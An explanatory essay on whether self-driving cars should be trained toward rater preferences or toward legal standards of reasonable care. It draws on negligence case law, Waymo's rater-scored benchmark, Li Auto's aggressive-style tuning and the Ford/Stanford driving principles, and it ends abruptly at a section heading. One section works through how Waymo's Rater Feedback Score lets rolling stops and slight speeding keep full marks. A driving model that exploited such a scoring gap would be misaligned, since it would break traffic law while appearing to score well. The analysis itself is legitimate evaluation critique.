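# Rater preferences or reasonable care as the standard for self-driving cars and robots

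## What rater preferences, traffic rules and reasonable care each ask of a car

Engineers need a standard of conduct for training and testing self-driving cars and other robots. One candidate is the approval of raters, people whom developers recruit to judge examples of a machine's behaviour. The developers then train the machine to do what the raters score highest. The other candidate is the law, which governs driving through the traffic code and a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt anyone. A car that satisfies the raters, the traffic code or the duty of care usually satisfies the other two.

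A car reaches an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at two in the morning, when the streets are empty. It can roll through at walking pace, or it can halt and then go. Raters who watch from the passenger's point of view may well prefer the roll, which is smoother and quicker and is what many of them would do themselves. The traffic code requires the car to halt even when the streets are empty. What reasonable care requires depends on the junction. If a tall hedge hides the side road, a careful driver halts at the line, creeps forward until she can see past the hedge, and perhaps halts again. A car that stops for a full second and then accelerates past the hedge has obeyed the stop sign but driven carelessly. If there are open fields on every side, a slow roll seems to endanger no one, though that helps the driver less in court than one might expect.

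### How human judgments train a machine

The simplest way to train a car on human judgment is imitation learning, which needs no raters. Engineers record people driving and train a model to produce a trajectory (the car's path and speed over the next few seconds) from the lanes, signs and other vehicles in the scene. Training brings the model's trajectory closer to the one the human drove. The model picks up the drivers' habits as well as their skill, so if most of them rolled through stop signs at empty intersections, the model will too.

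Raters come in when developers want something better than the average recording. A rater sees a scene with one or more possible trajectories and either gives each a score or picks the better of two. Choosing between a pair is often easier, because one person's six out of ten is another's eight. Raters cannot watch every manoeuvre that a car tries in training, so engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. A common version gives each trajectory a number r, its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

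P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two options have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either one. As the gap between the rewards grows, raters become more likely to choose the option with the higher reward. If three in four raters choose the rolling stop over the full stop, the fitted reward for the rolling stop is about 1.1 higher.

In reinforcement learning, the driving model then generates trajectories in simulation, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for straying far from the imitation-trained model, because the reward model is reliable only for driving that resembles what the raters saw. It can mistakenly give high scores to trajectories that are very different.

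One rater in four wanted the full stop, but a model that simply maximises the reward in the last step rolls every time, so its behaviour doesn't reflect the disagreement. The procedure also takes no account of the law unless the raters happen to care about it, the developer instructs them to mark down unlawful manoeuvres, or engineers add a separate constraint that rules such manoeuvres out. A preference-derived target, meaning any goal for training or testing that a developer computes from raters' judgments, therefore depends a good deal on what the developer asked the raters.

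### Rules, standards and the reasonable person

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving speed. A ban on driving above 25 miles per hour is a rule that applies in all circumstances, while a ban on driving at excessive speed in bad weather is a standard, which requires somebody to decide what speed was excessive in the conditions. Rules are easier to apply and to program, but standards cover situations that nobody listed in advance.

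Traffic codes contain both precise rules and standards that require judgement. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that American states adapt for their own codes. Under it, a driver must keep a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent" and stay within a single lane "as nearly as practicable". An engineer has to translate those phrases into distances in metres. An absolute speed limit or a stop sign leaves no room for interpretation. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely break such rules, but find no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous one outside an emergency. Courts can apply the rules literally. In Florida, a vehicle standing more than twelve inches from the kerb gave police sufficient grounds for a traffic stop.

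Reasonable care is a standard that applies to drivers in addition to the code. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. The measure is objective. Rane recounts the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land despite his neighbour's repeated warnings that it could catch fire. It did, and the fire burned down the neighbour's property. The man pleaded that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen the fire, but the court made him pay.

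The reasonable person also differs from the average person. In Rane's example, the reasonable person does not text while driving, although the average person may occasionally do so. This matters for imitation learning because recordings of ordinary drivers include the texting.

A driver's duty of reasonable care is mostly to keep a lookout and control the vehicle. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a standard instruction that judges read to juries, requires drivers to watch for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles and to control their speed and movement. Under the cases it cites, a driver within the speed limit must still anticipate people in the street, a driver with sun or headlights in the eyes still has the duty, and a minor who drives must meet the adult standard. If courts apply these rulings to machines, a car whose cameras fail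 in low sun will have no excuse for driving on as if it could see.

### When breaking a rule counts as negligence

Breaking a traffic rule can also breach the duty of care. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, an unexcused breach of a safety statute counts as negligence. The classic American case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se*. A car rounding a bend at night hit a buggy travelling without the lights required by statute. The buggy's driver died, and his widow sued. The trial judge let the jurors give the missing lights whatever weight they liked, and they found the dead man blameless. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that this instruction was wrong. "Jurors have no dispensing power by which they may relax the duty", he wrote, and leaving off the lights without excuse was negligence in itself.

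It is hard to see why a panel of raters would have more. Jurors answer a different question from raters, though both are groups of ordinary people judging somebody's driving. A judge instructs a juror to decide what a careful person would have done. The juror hears evidence about the risks, and where a safety statute applies, she cannot waive it because she finds it fussy. A developer could ask raters the juror's question, but that is different from asking them which ride they prefer.

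Cardozo also limited the doctrine. The breach has to help cause the harm, so a car that rolls through a stop sign and hits a parked van two streets later is not liable for the van because of the stop sign. California spells out the conditions, as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025) sets them out:

- The defendant broke a statute, ordinance or regulation.
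- The breach caused death or injury to a person or damage to property.
- The harm was of the kind that the rule exists to prevent.
- The victim belonged to the class of people whom the rule protects.

Proof of all four raises a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. The presumption can decide a case. In *Drury v. Ryan*, a March 2025 California appeal, a driver turning left across three lanes collided with the plaintiff, apparently after failing to yield. *Negligence per se instruction required where statute explicitly spells out the standard*, by the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2025), reports that the trial judge read the jury the right-of-way statute and the ordinary reasonable-person instruction, but refused to give the one on negligence per se. The jury found no negligence. The Court of Appeal reversed and ordered a new trial.

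Obeying the traffic rules does not create a matching presumption of care. A driver who obeys every written rule may still be negligent, and the Judicial Council of California tells jurors who find no violation to decide separately whether the driver took reasonable care. If the car stops for a second and then speeds past the hedge, the stop does not protect it from a finding of negligence.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* (2025), another of the state's standard texts, lists four excuses for a breach: incapacity, inability to comply despite reasonable care, an emergency that the driver did not cause, and a greater risk of harm from obeying than from disobeying. It leaves room for other justifications, but whoever broke the rule has to prove the excuse. The test is what one might expect of a person of ordinary prudence "who desired to comply with the law",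 so it is unlikely to excuse a driver who rolls through stop signs out of habit.

The best-known statement of the excuse about greater risk is in a New York case about pedestrians. On a dark Sunday evening in December, Anna Tedla and her brother John Bachek were wheeling baby carriages full of junk along the right-hand roadway of Sunrise Highway. The statute required pedestrians to keep to the left, where they would face oncoming cars, but traffic was very heavy on the left and light on the right. A car hit them from behind, injuring Tedla and killing Bachek. The defendants argued that walking on the wrong side barred any recovery of damages.

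Judge Lehman (1939), in *Tedla v. Ellman*, rejected the argument by distinguishing two kinds of statute. Some prescribe a safeguard, such as lights on a buggy, and obeying them cannot add to the danger. Others, the rules of the road, coordinate people under usual conditions, and following them strictly in unusual conditions can cause the accidents they were meant to prevent. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that the legislature wanted pedestrians to walk into the worse traffic. Departing from the rule without good cause was still a wrong. Lehman also quoted, with approval, a legal encyclopaedia under which a person may be at fault for sticking too rigidly to the rules of the road when departing from them would have averted an injury. Two judges dissented, relying on *Martin v. Herzog*.

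*Tedla* does not excuse the car for failing to stop at the empty junction. Unless there is ice or a lorry close behind, stopping there endangers nobody. It takes a few seconds, and California's list of excuses does not include saving time. The case does support a car that crosses a lane line to avoid a fallen cyclist, and it counts against a car programmed never to cross lane lines.

These excuses apply in a suit for damages. A driver who contests a ticket needs a defence to the offence itself. The main candidate is necessity, which generally requires an imminent danger and no reasonable lawful way to avoid it.

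### Custom and the cost of precautions

Courts accept custom, meaning what people in an activity usually do, as evidence of reasonable care, but custom does not settle the matter. The usual argument for the rolling stop, that everybody does it, is an argument from custom. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing strings of coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale came on and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. If they had, their masters would have heard an evening forecast of stronger winds and, the court thought, would have taken shelter, as four other tows did after a milder forecast that morning. Only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with radios. The rest relied at most on sets that crew members had brought aboard for themselves.

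Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable all the same. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts have the last word on what care requires. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and they gave warning of dangers that a tug could learn of in no other way. (The case was easier than its fame suggests, since there was no settled custom against radios; some tugs had them and some did not.)

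Raters' scores play much the same role as custom. They are decent evidence of what people accept from a car, and an automated car that drives in a way nobody expects creates risks of its own. But a whole panel can misjudge a risk, as the tug owners did.

How, then, does a court decide that everybody is being careless? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave the best-known answer. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her. Tugs nearby could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of her, had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody on board noticed the leak. Whether her owner should have kept him there depended, Hand wrote, on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size of the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate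 precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

P, L and B all vary with the circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbour raises P, and a rule that the bargee may never go ashore would make B very large. Because the harbour was busy and the January days were short, Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether the same was true at night, when custom might decide the matter. He used the algebra only to make the idea clearer.

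Suppose, for illustration, that a full stop at an empty junction takes three seconds and the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. The burden B in the formula is then a little under two cents. If a collision would do $1 million of harm, stopping is worthwhile as soon as it lowers the chance of that collision by more than about one in sixty million. No rater can see a difference that small in a clip. Raters see the delay and the jolt but have to imagine the harm, because nearly every clip of a rolling stop ends without any. One driver at one junction can perhaps ignore such a risk, but a developer's choice applies at every junction its fleet crosses.

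### Who counts as the driver

Reasonable care and most of the traffic code are duties of a driver, so it matters whether a human still fills that role. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. These levels are driver assistance, and the human watches the road throughout and remains the responsible driver. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task in certain conditions but can call on a human to take over. At Level 4 it needs no human within set conditions, such as one city in fair weather, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems.

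The legal consequences of rolling through a stop sign therefore depend on whether the car has a human driver. With driver assistance, such as the Tesla software recalled in 2022 for rolling through stop signs, the person in the seat should have braked, and an officer can ticket that person. The maker may still be liable for a defective design, but that is a product claim, separate from the driver's negligence. In a car with no human driver, nobody is there to catch the mistake. Sensors and software have to keep the lookout that a jury would expect of a person, and a company decides in advance how careful that lookout will be.

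For that company, "meeting the legal standard" may mean that the car breaks no written rule, or that it takes reasonable care. The car that halts and then accelerates past the hedge obeys the rule but does not take reasonable care. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid hitting a fallen cyclist breaks a rule, but a reasonable driver would do the same. Training and testing therefore have three possible targets: the trajectory that raters score highest, the one that complies strictly with the traffic code, and the one that a reasonable driver would take. These can differ, which raises the questions of which one a developer should aim at and who gets to decide.

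## Waymo's rater-scored driving data

The clearest published example of a preference-derived target comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. In 2025 it released WOD-E2E, a set of 4,021 recorded driving scenes, with a formula that uses raters' scores to grade any planned trajectory. "E2E" stands for end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images into a trajectory, without separate modules for detecting objects or predicting where they will go. Waymo also published the raters' instructions, so readers can work out how much a traffic violation lowers a trajectory's score.

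### How the raters score a scene

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected rare events for *WOD-E2E* because most driving datasets consist of uneventful trips on which even a crude model does well. When they tried their method on 6.4 million miles of logs, automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles that met criteria such as a cyclist losing control or debris in the lane, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has video from eight cameras. Researchers get 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for validation. The other 1,505 form a test set, for which Waymo withholds the raters' scores.

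The filters for intersections select "complex interactions" at stop signs, among other things. They probably exclude empty intersections, so a model's results on WOD-E2E mostly reflect how it drives when other road users are present.

Labelling begins with finding the critical moment, when the car has to make a decision. A labeller watches the whole clip, works out the right decision, picks the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond, and writes down the reason for choosing it. An existing motion-prediction model then proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. Software sorts these by speed, acceleration and lane changes and draws a varied sample, usually of fewer than twelve. A rater chooses three trajectories from the sample. At least one must be good driving, and the other two should do something different and may be worse.

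Each of the three starts with 10 points, and the rater takes points off for faults.

| What the rater checks | Example of a fault | Points off |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | A breach of traffic law, including the rules on emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Need for braking | Sudden, needless or over-cautious braking | 1 |
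| Efficiency | Hesitating, or over-reacting to distant road users | 1 |

Raters add the deductions together and can take off more when several faults occur together. In every scene, the best of the three trajectories scores at least 6 points, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

These raters are closer to driving examiners than to passengers. Waymo trains them, and a rater who follows the instructions will mark down a rolling stop even if she makes rolling stops herself. The scores therefore reflect traffic law because Waymo included it in the instructions. *NORD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which presents a driving model built for this benchmark, describes the three trajectories as varying driving preferences. That description makes the scores sound more like a matter of taste than they are.

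However, a trajectory that rolls through the stop sign but is otherwise faultless scores 8, the same as one that stops fully but loses a point for braking too early and another for hesitating before setting off. Waymo's raters, like the jurors in *Martin v. Herzog*, may not waive the rule, but the scoring lets a model offset a breach of the law by driving a little more smoothly. A rulebook, which ranks driving rules by priority, can prevent that trade-off. Two major faults still leave 6 points, so a trajectory that breaks the law and also reacts late can count as safe and feasible.

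The rubric also deducts as much for a legal fault as for a safety fault. Read literally, it penalizes rolling through an empty junction as heavily as a near miss with a pedestrian. Most raters would presumably want to deduct more for the near miss, but the instructions provide for extra deductions only when there are several faults at once.

Three of the five items come close to what a jury would consider. A driver who reacts late or nearly hits someone has probably failed to keep a lookout or to control the car. Human raters can also excuse a breach that a fixed formula would penalise. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) makes this argument against an older automatic measure, the PDM score, which combines collisions, comfort, progress and staying on the drivable area. That measure penalises a car for leaving the road even to avoid a crash, whereas a rater can see why the car did so. Judge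 Lehman reasoned in much the same way about the pedestrians in *Tedla*.

On the other hand, Waymo's raters know things that no driver could have known. Their viewing tool plays the full 20 seconds, so they can check each candidate trajectory against what the other road users went on to do. At the junction with the tall hedge, if no car came out during the recording, a rater can see that the driver didn't need to creep forward and may take off a point for hesitation. But reasonable care depends on the risk at the time of the decision, which is the P in Hand's formula. Most precautions turn out to be unnecessary, and raters who know the outcome could undervalue those.

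### The Rater Feedback Score

Raters score only three trajectories per scene, and a model's plan will never exactly match any of them. Waymo's formula, the Rater Feedback Score, uses those three scores to score other plans according to how close they are to the rated trajectories. Unlike the reward models in the previous section, the formula needs no training.

Around each rated trajectory the formula draws a rectangle, the trust region, at three seconds and again at five. A plan inside the rectangle gets the rated trajectory's score s in full. Outside it, the score falls off exponentially:

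s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m is the larger of Δlng/τlng and Δlat/τlat.

Here Δlng is the gap between the plan and the rated trajectory along the direction of travel, and Δlat is the sideways gap. Each τ is a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as a match. A plan that exceeds a tolerance by 10% keeps 79% of the score. One that exceeds it by 40% keeps 40%, and one at twice the tolerance keeps 10%.

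At full size the tolerances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, since a metre matters more to a car that is barely moving. If v is the speed at which the rated trajectory starts, in metres per second, then all four tolerances are multiplied by

scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4)/(11 − 1.4)

for speeds between 1.4 and 11. Below 1.4 the scale stays at 0.5, and above 11 (about 25 miles per hour) it stays at 1.

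At each of the two times, the formula compares the plan with all three rated trajectories and keeps the highest result. It then averages the two results and raises any average below 4 to 4, so once a plan is bad enough, making it worse doesn't lower its score. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a plan gets a 4 for turning right where all three rated trajectories turn left. A plan that drove into the cars waiting at the junction would also get a 4, provided it was far enough from any trajectory that the raters had scored well.

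Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives slightly different rules. A plan's score comes from the closest rated trajectory rather than the one that gives the highest result, and the floor of 4 applies only to plans outside every trust region. The two versions should agree for most plans but may differ at a stop sign.

### Can the score detect a rolling stop?

In a hypothetical scene, a car is 10 metres from a stop line and travelling at 5 metres per second, about 11 miles per hour. The trajectory that the raters scored 10 brakes evenly, stops at the line after four seconds, and is still there at five. The scale at this speed is 0.6875, so the tolerances along the road are 2.75 metres at three seconds and 4.95 metres at five.

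Now suppose a model's plan brakes in exactly the same way until it slows to 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace, and then keeps rolling. It crosses the line after 3.4 seconds without stopping. At three seconds it is 2.5 centimetres ahead of the rated trajectory, and at five seconds 2.4 metres ahead. Both gaps are well within the tolerances, so the plan scores 10.

The table adds some less modest plans. For all of them, the full stop is the only rated trajectory close enough to count.

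| Plan | Metres ahead at 3 s | Metres ahead at 5 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rolls across the line and stays at walking pace | 0.03 | 2.40 | 10 |
| Rolls across, then accelerates at 2 m/s² | 0.03 | 4.96 | 9.98 |
| Rolls across, then accelerates at 3 m/s² | 0.03 | 6.24 | 7.7 |
| Does not slow down at all | 5.63 | 15.00 | 4 |

The score therefore penalizes a car that ignores the stop sign and, to a lesser extent, one that rolls through and then accelerates hard, but it doesn't penalize an ordinary rolling stop. Stopping is a matter of speed, and the formula compares only positions at two instants. It uses speed just to set the tolerances. Waymo says it made the tolerance along the road wide because distance is hard to judge from camera images. That is sensible for a benchmark that gives models no other sensor data, but a full stop and a rolling stop differ almost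 entirely along the road, so the wide tolerance hides the difference.

The outcome changes if one of the raters' three trajectories is a rolling stop, scored 8 after losing 2 points for the legal fault. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, a rolling plan still scores 10, because it also lies within the trust region of the full stop and the formula keeps the higher score. Under the challenge page's rule, the plan takes the score of the closest trajectory, the rolling stop, and gets 8. Whether the breach lowers the plan's score therefore depends on which version of the formula a developer uses and whether a rater chose a rolling stop as one of the three trajectories.

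A speeding plan can keep full marks in the same way. If the rated trajectory holds 25 miles per hour on a road where that is the limit, a plan that starts level with it and goes a little under 3 miles per hour faster is unlawful but stays inside the trust region at both times.

A careful plan can score badly. Suppose the car has stopped beside the tall hedge, and all three rated trajectories pull away at once, at 1.5 metres per second squared. A plan that creeps forward at half a metre per second to see round the hedge is more than 5 metres behind them after three seconds. At that starting speed the tolerance is only 2 metres, so the plan scores 4. This happens only if no rater chose a creeping trajectory. Good raters might well choose one, but they have less reason to if they have seen that nothing was coming.

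The Rater Feedback Score is meant to compare models in unusual situations, where the main question is whether the car swerves, brakes or carries on. A tolerance of a few metres is fine for that purpose, but it is too coarse to check compliance with a rule that depends on whether the wheels stopped.

### What developers have achieved with it

Xu and colleagues tested the score on a simple baseline, a version of Google's Gemini Flash that they fine-tuned to output trajectories. They checked whether the score rose with changes they expected to improve the model's driving in rare situations. On an internal test set, the baseline scored 7.14. Training it on the WOD-E2E scenes raised that to 7.22, giving it several camera views raised it to 7.30, and having it generate several plans before choosing one raised it to 7.39. The order is as they expected, but the steps are small, and the result doesn't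 show which of the raters' five items improved.

The supplement to *WOD-E2E* describes a better check. The researchers made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and measured things such as collisions, leaving the road and progress. The trajectory with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best in the simulator in 82% of cases. For average distance error, the older measure, the figure was 51%. This is decent evidence that the score tracks safety in the sense of avoiding crashes. The simulator measurements named in the supplement do not include stopping at stop signs or keeping to the speed limit.

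Average distance error is the mean gap in metres between a plan and a single reference trajectory, so a different but equally good way of driving counts as a mistake. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between distance error and Rater Feedback Score. One entry, WayNet, had among the lowest distance errors and one of the poorer Rater Feedback Scores, while another, HMVLM, showed the reverse. This is a reason for anyone who wants a car that people approve of to ask people, since copying one recorded drive more closely doesn't reliably win their approval.

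The winning model of 2025 was trained partly on the rater score itself. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) started with an open 3-billion-parameter vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text). The model was first trained to imitate 83 hours of ordinary Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes, together with written explanations generated by a larger model. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on the 479 validation scenes that have public rater scores. The model produced eight plans for a scene, and training reinforced those that the rater-score formula scored above the average of the eight. The only other reward was for writing the trajectory in the correct format.

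The second stage took twelve hours on four processors and raised the score on the hidden test set from 7.91 to 7.986. The gain was small, and 7.91 would already have won. Xu and colleagues compare Poutine with AutoVLA, a similar model that scored 7.556 after reinforcement learning with distance error as the reward, and attribute the difference in gains mainly to the choice of reward. They may be right, but the two models also differed in their training data and written explanations, so the comparison can't confirm it.

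Rowe and colleagues also applied the formula to the trajectories that the recorded vehicles actually drove in the validation scenes, and these averaged only 8.13. Some of Waymo's recordings show human drivers and others its automated system, and Rowe and colleagues call both expert driving. Either the raters often preferred something else, or the recorded trajectory often fell outside the trust regions of the ones they liked. A model that copied the recordings perfectly would therefore score nearly two points below full marks. Poutine reached 8.12 on the same scenes by imitation alone, so copying the recordings more closely would have gained it little.

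Others have since built the score into training. *FROST-Drive* (2026) uses a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) designed to optimise the Rater Feedback Score directly. In *GGDriver*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train the last stage of their planner to predict the score of each of 64 candidate plans, and the car follows the plan with the highest predicted score. Their comparison of ten methods shows that distance error and the Rater Feedback Score can rank methods differently. FROST-Drive has the largest distance error, 3.565 metres over five seconds, but a better Rater Feedback Score than three models with errors below 3 metres.

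By late 2026 the best published results on the hidden test set were only slightly above 8.1. GGDriver reached 8.110 in November. The month before, Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, had reported 8.135. They took Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and added a controller that decides, at each step of producing the trajectory, how strongly the written reasoning should steer it. (Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards are still open.)

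Scores rose by about 0.15 points in the sixteen months from Poutine to Seo and Joa. Based on the raters' deductions, that gain could mean one fewer legal fault in every thirteen scenes or one fewer instance of needless braking in every seven. It could also come from plans that are closer to the preferred trajectory but contain just as many faults. Because the score is a single total, a developer who wants to know whether a model breaks traffic laws less often has to test that separately.

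The benchmark is limited evidence of how any car would perform on the road, because a model only submits a five-second plan and never drives it, so its mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the cost of simulating realistic camera images. The benchmark is also poor evidence of how Waymo trains its robotaxis. Waymo licenses the data for non-commercial use, to help outside researchers, and the data includes only camera images, whereas the company's main driving model also uses lidar and radar (Tsui, 2026, *ML at Waymo*). The dataset doesn't show whether Waymo uses similar rater scores in its commercial work or imposes traffic rules as hard constraints.

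### Training towards an aggressive style

Waymo's raters have to consider the law, but a project at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto asked about driving style instead. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) argued that imitation learning produces an average style that pleases few drivers. They wanted cars to suit different drivers, so their method, TrajHF, adjusts a trained model towards a chosen style, which in their experiments was "aggressive".

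Labelling ordinary driving by hand was slow, and much of it has no particular style, so the researchers first looked for examples in takeovers, when a human driver takes control back from the system. They sorted these into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find the kinds of situations where style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, and human inspectors checked a random sample.

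In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates eight plans per scene. The reward depends on how close each plan is to what the aggressive human driver did, with half the weight on the average distance over the whole trajectory and half on the distance at its end. A standard second term keeps the model near its original behaviour. Nobody scores the plans during training, and the preference enters earlier, through the choice of which drivers to imitate. The reward doesn't account for legality, so if the drivers in the clips cut across a solid line, the reward is higher when the model does the same.

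To test the result, Li and colleagues picked the 199 clips in which the original model had strayed furthest from the aggressive style. Five professional annotators compared its plans with the adjusted model's, without knowing which was which, and said which suited the style better. They judged the adjusted model better or equal in 75% of cases, against 65% for a version trained on the same clips by plain imitation. Both figures count ties in the model's favour, and the original model was bound to seem too cautious in these clips, so 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the method did make the driving more aggressive, as intended.

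In one of their examples, vulnerable road users (people such as pedestrians and cyclists) and a parked vehicle are ahead in the car's lane, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The original model plans to stay behind the vulnerable road users. The adjusted model moves into the oncoming lane to pass them, which Li and colleagues describe as more aggressive and efficient. In another example, the original model already plans to go round, and the adjusted model does so considerably faster.

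Crossing into the other lane to overtake a cyclist can be lawful and careful, depending on the road markings, the gap in oncoming traffic and the room the car leaves the cyclist. Under Waymo's rubric, a rater who thought the gap too small would take off 2 points for safety, and 2 more if the manoeuvre broke a rule. The rater might take off 1 point for inefficiency if the car stayed behind. Li and colleagues' annotators had to say which plan better fitted an aggressive style, and the overtaking plan fits that style better even if the gap is too small.

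Li and colleagues say the model stays within safety limits, and they report a PDM score of nearly 94 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark. But they trained a model without Li Auto's data for that test, so the score is not evidence that the aggressive version is safe.

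## The Ford and Stanford principles for lawful driving decisions

Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law. When it began developing automated vehicles, its engineers had to decide whether that policy applied to a car without a driver, and when, if ever, such a car might break a traffic rule. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked with them on the question, describes the project in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). The project produced the exceptional driving principles, which D'Amato and colleagues published in 2022. The principles base their standard on statutes, jury instructions and court decisions, rather than on raters' judgments as Waymo's benchmark does. At the time of the interview, Ford was using them to write requirements for its automated vehicles.

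### The four principles in order

Under Principle 0, the first principle, an automated driving system must maintain a strict duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.

Principle 1 covers emergencies. The system may set aside a specific traffic rule if four conditions hold:

- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or lessen it.
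- There is no way to avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
- The system predicts that obeying would cause greater harm.
- Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to another road user.

Under principle 2A, the system must obey explicit rules, such as a stop sign, unless principle 1 excuses it. Principle 2B applies to rules that call for judgement, with words like "practicable" or "when safe to do so". Under those rules, the system should choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

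Under these principles, the car stops at the empty junction at two in the morning, because the sign is explicit and no collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues say that a developer who thinks a rule slows traffic without improving safety should raise it with regulators, instead of letting programmers choose which laws to follow. They also favour strictness on policy grounds, because human drivers may ignore a new rule, but a fleet that obeys the traffic code will change its behaviour when legislators change the code.

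### The law behind the principles

Besides its rules on lane-keeping and following distance, the Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable and prudent in the conditions. All three basic duties call for judgement, so they fall under principle 2B. The code also requires drivers to take due care towards pedestrians whatever its other provisions allow, which is close to principle 0.

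D'Amato and colleagues also draw on *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles* (1959), a case behind the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction on driving. Under *Guyton*, a driver must swerve as well as brake if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A car that can only brake in its lane may therefore fall short of reasonable care.

D'Amato and colleagues rely on a Texas case to determine when the car may leave its lane. In that case, a Jeep weaved across its lane until an officer pulled it over. Judge Yeary (2016), in *James Edward Leming v. The State of Texas*, wrote that leaving the lane is no offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues present this as the court's ruling and say it gives developers considerable clarity. But only four judges supported that part of the opinion, and four others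 disagreed with its reading of the statute.

Principle 1 comes mostly from the necessity defence. Florida's standard jury instruction has six elements, which the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2024) restated in a case about duress.

| What a Florida jury must find | Counterpart in principle 1 |
|---|---|
| The defendant reasonably believed in a danger that he had not intentionally caused | None |
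| The danger threatened significant harm to him or someone else | The harm is a collision |
| The harm was real, imminent and impending | The collision is imminent |
| He had no reasonable way to avoid the danger except by the offence | No lawful manoeuvre avoids the collision |
| He committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger | Breaking the rule is necessary |
| The harm he avoided outweighed the harm he caused | Obeying would cause greater harm |

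The principles fit Florida's list well but not exactly. Principle 1 counts any collision as harm, however slight, so the car does not have to compare injuries. Its fourth condition has no counterpart in Florida's list. A Florida jury could weigh a cyclist's life against an oncoming car's dented door, but the principles forbid denting the door to save the cyclist because the oncoming driver did nothing to cause the danger.

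The principles also drop the requirement that the defendant did not cause the danger. D'Amato and colleagues accept that a car which created its own emergency may lose the necessity defence, but still want it to avoid hurting people. How easily it would lose the defence depends on the state. California's test, which the legal research service Alexi quotes in *What is the test for the defense of necessity?*, excludes anyone who substantially contributed to the emergency. A car that follows too closely and then has to swerve over a line might keep the defence in Florida but lose it in California.

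D'Amato and colleagues illustrate the defence with a remark from a California case that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The defendant, Ronald Morris, was riding his motorcycle home, though they describe the case as one of reckless driving on the way to a hospital. According to the Appellate Department of the Superior Court of California (1987), he went through a red light and a stop sign in Ventura, outran a police motorcycle doing about 70 miles per hour, and passed cars in the bicycle lane. He later testified that he thought his girlfriend was having a miscarriage, though he had not mentioned it to the officer who ticketed him.

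In *People v. Morris*, Judge Yegan (1987) refused the defence because Morris could have telephoned for an ambulance. The remark about bleeding to death was an aside about drivers who have a medical emergency themselves or whose passengers do. So the decision is poor authority for breaking traffic rules to prevent harm. It better supports the second condition of principle 1, since telephoning was a lawful alternative.

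### A stopped truck and a fallen cyclist

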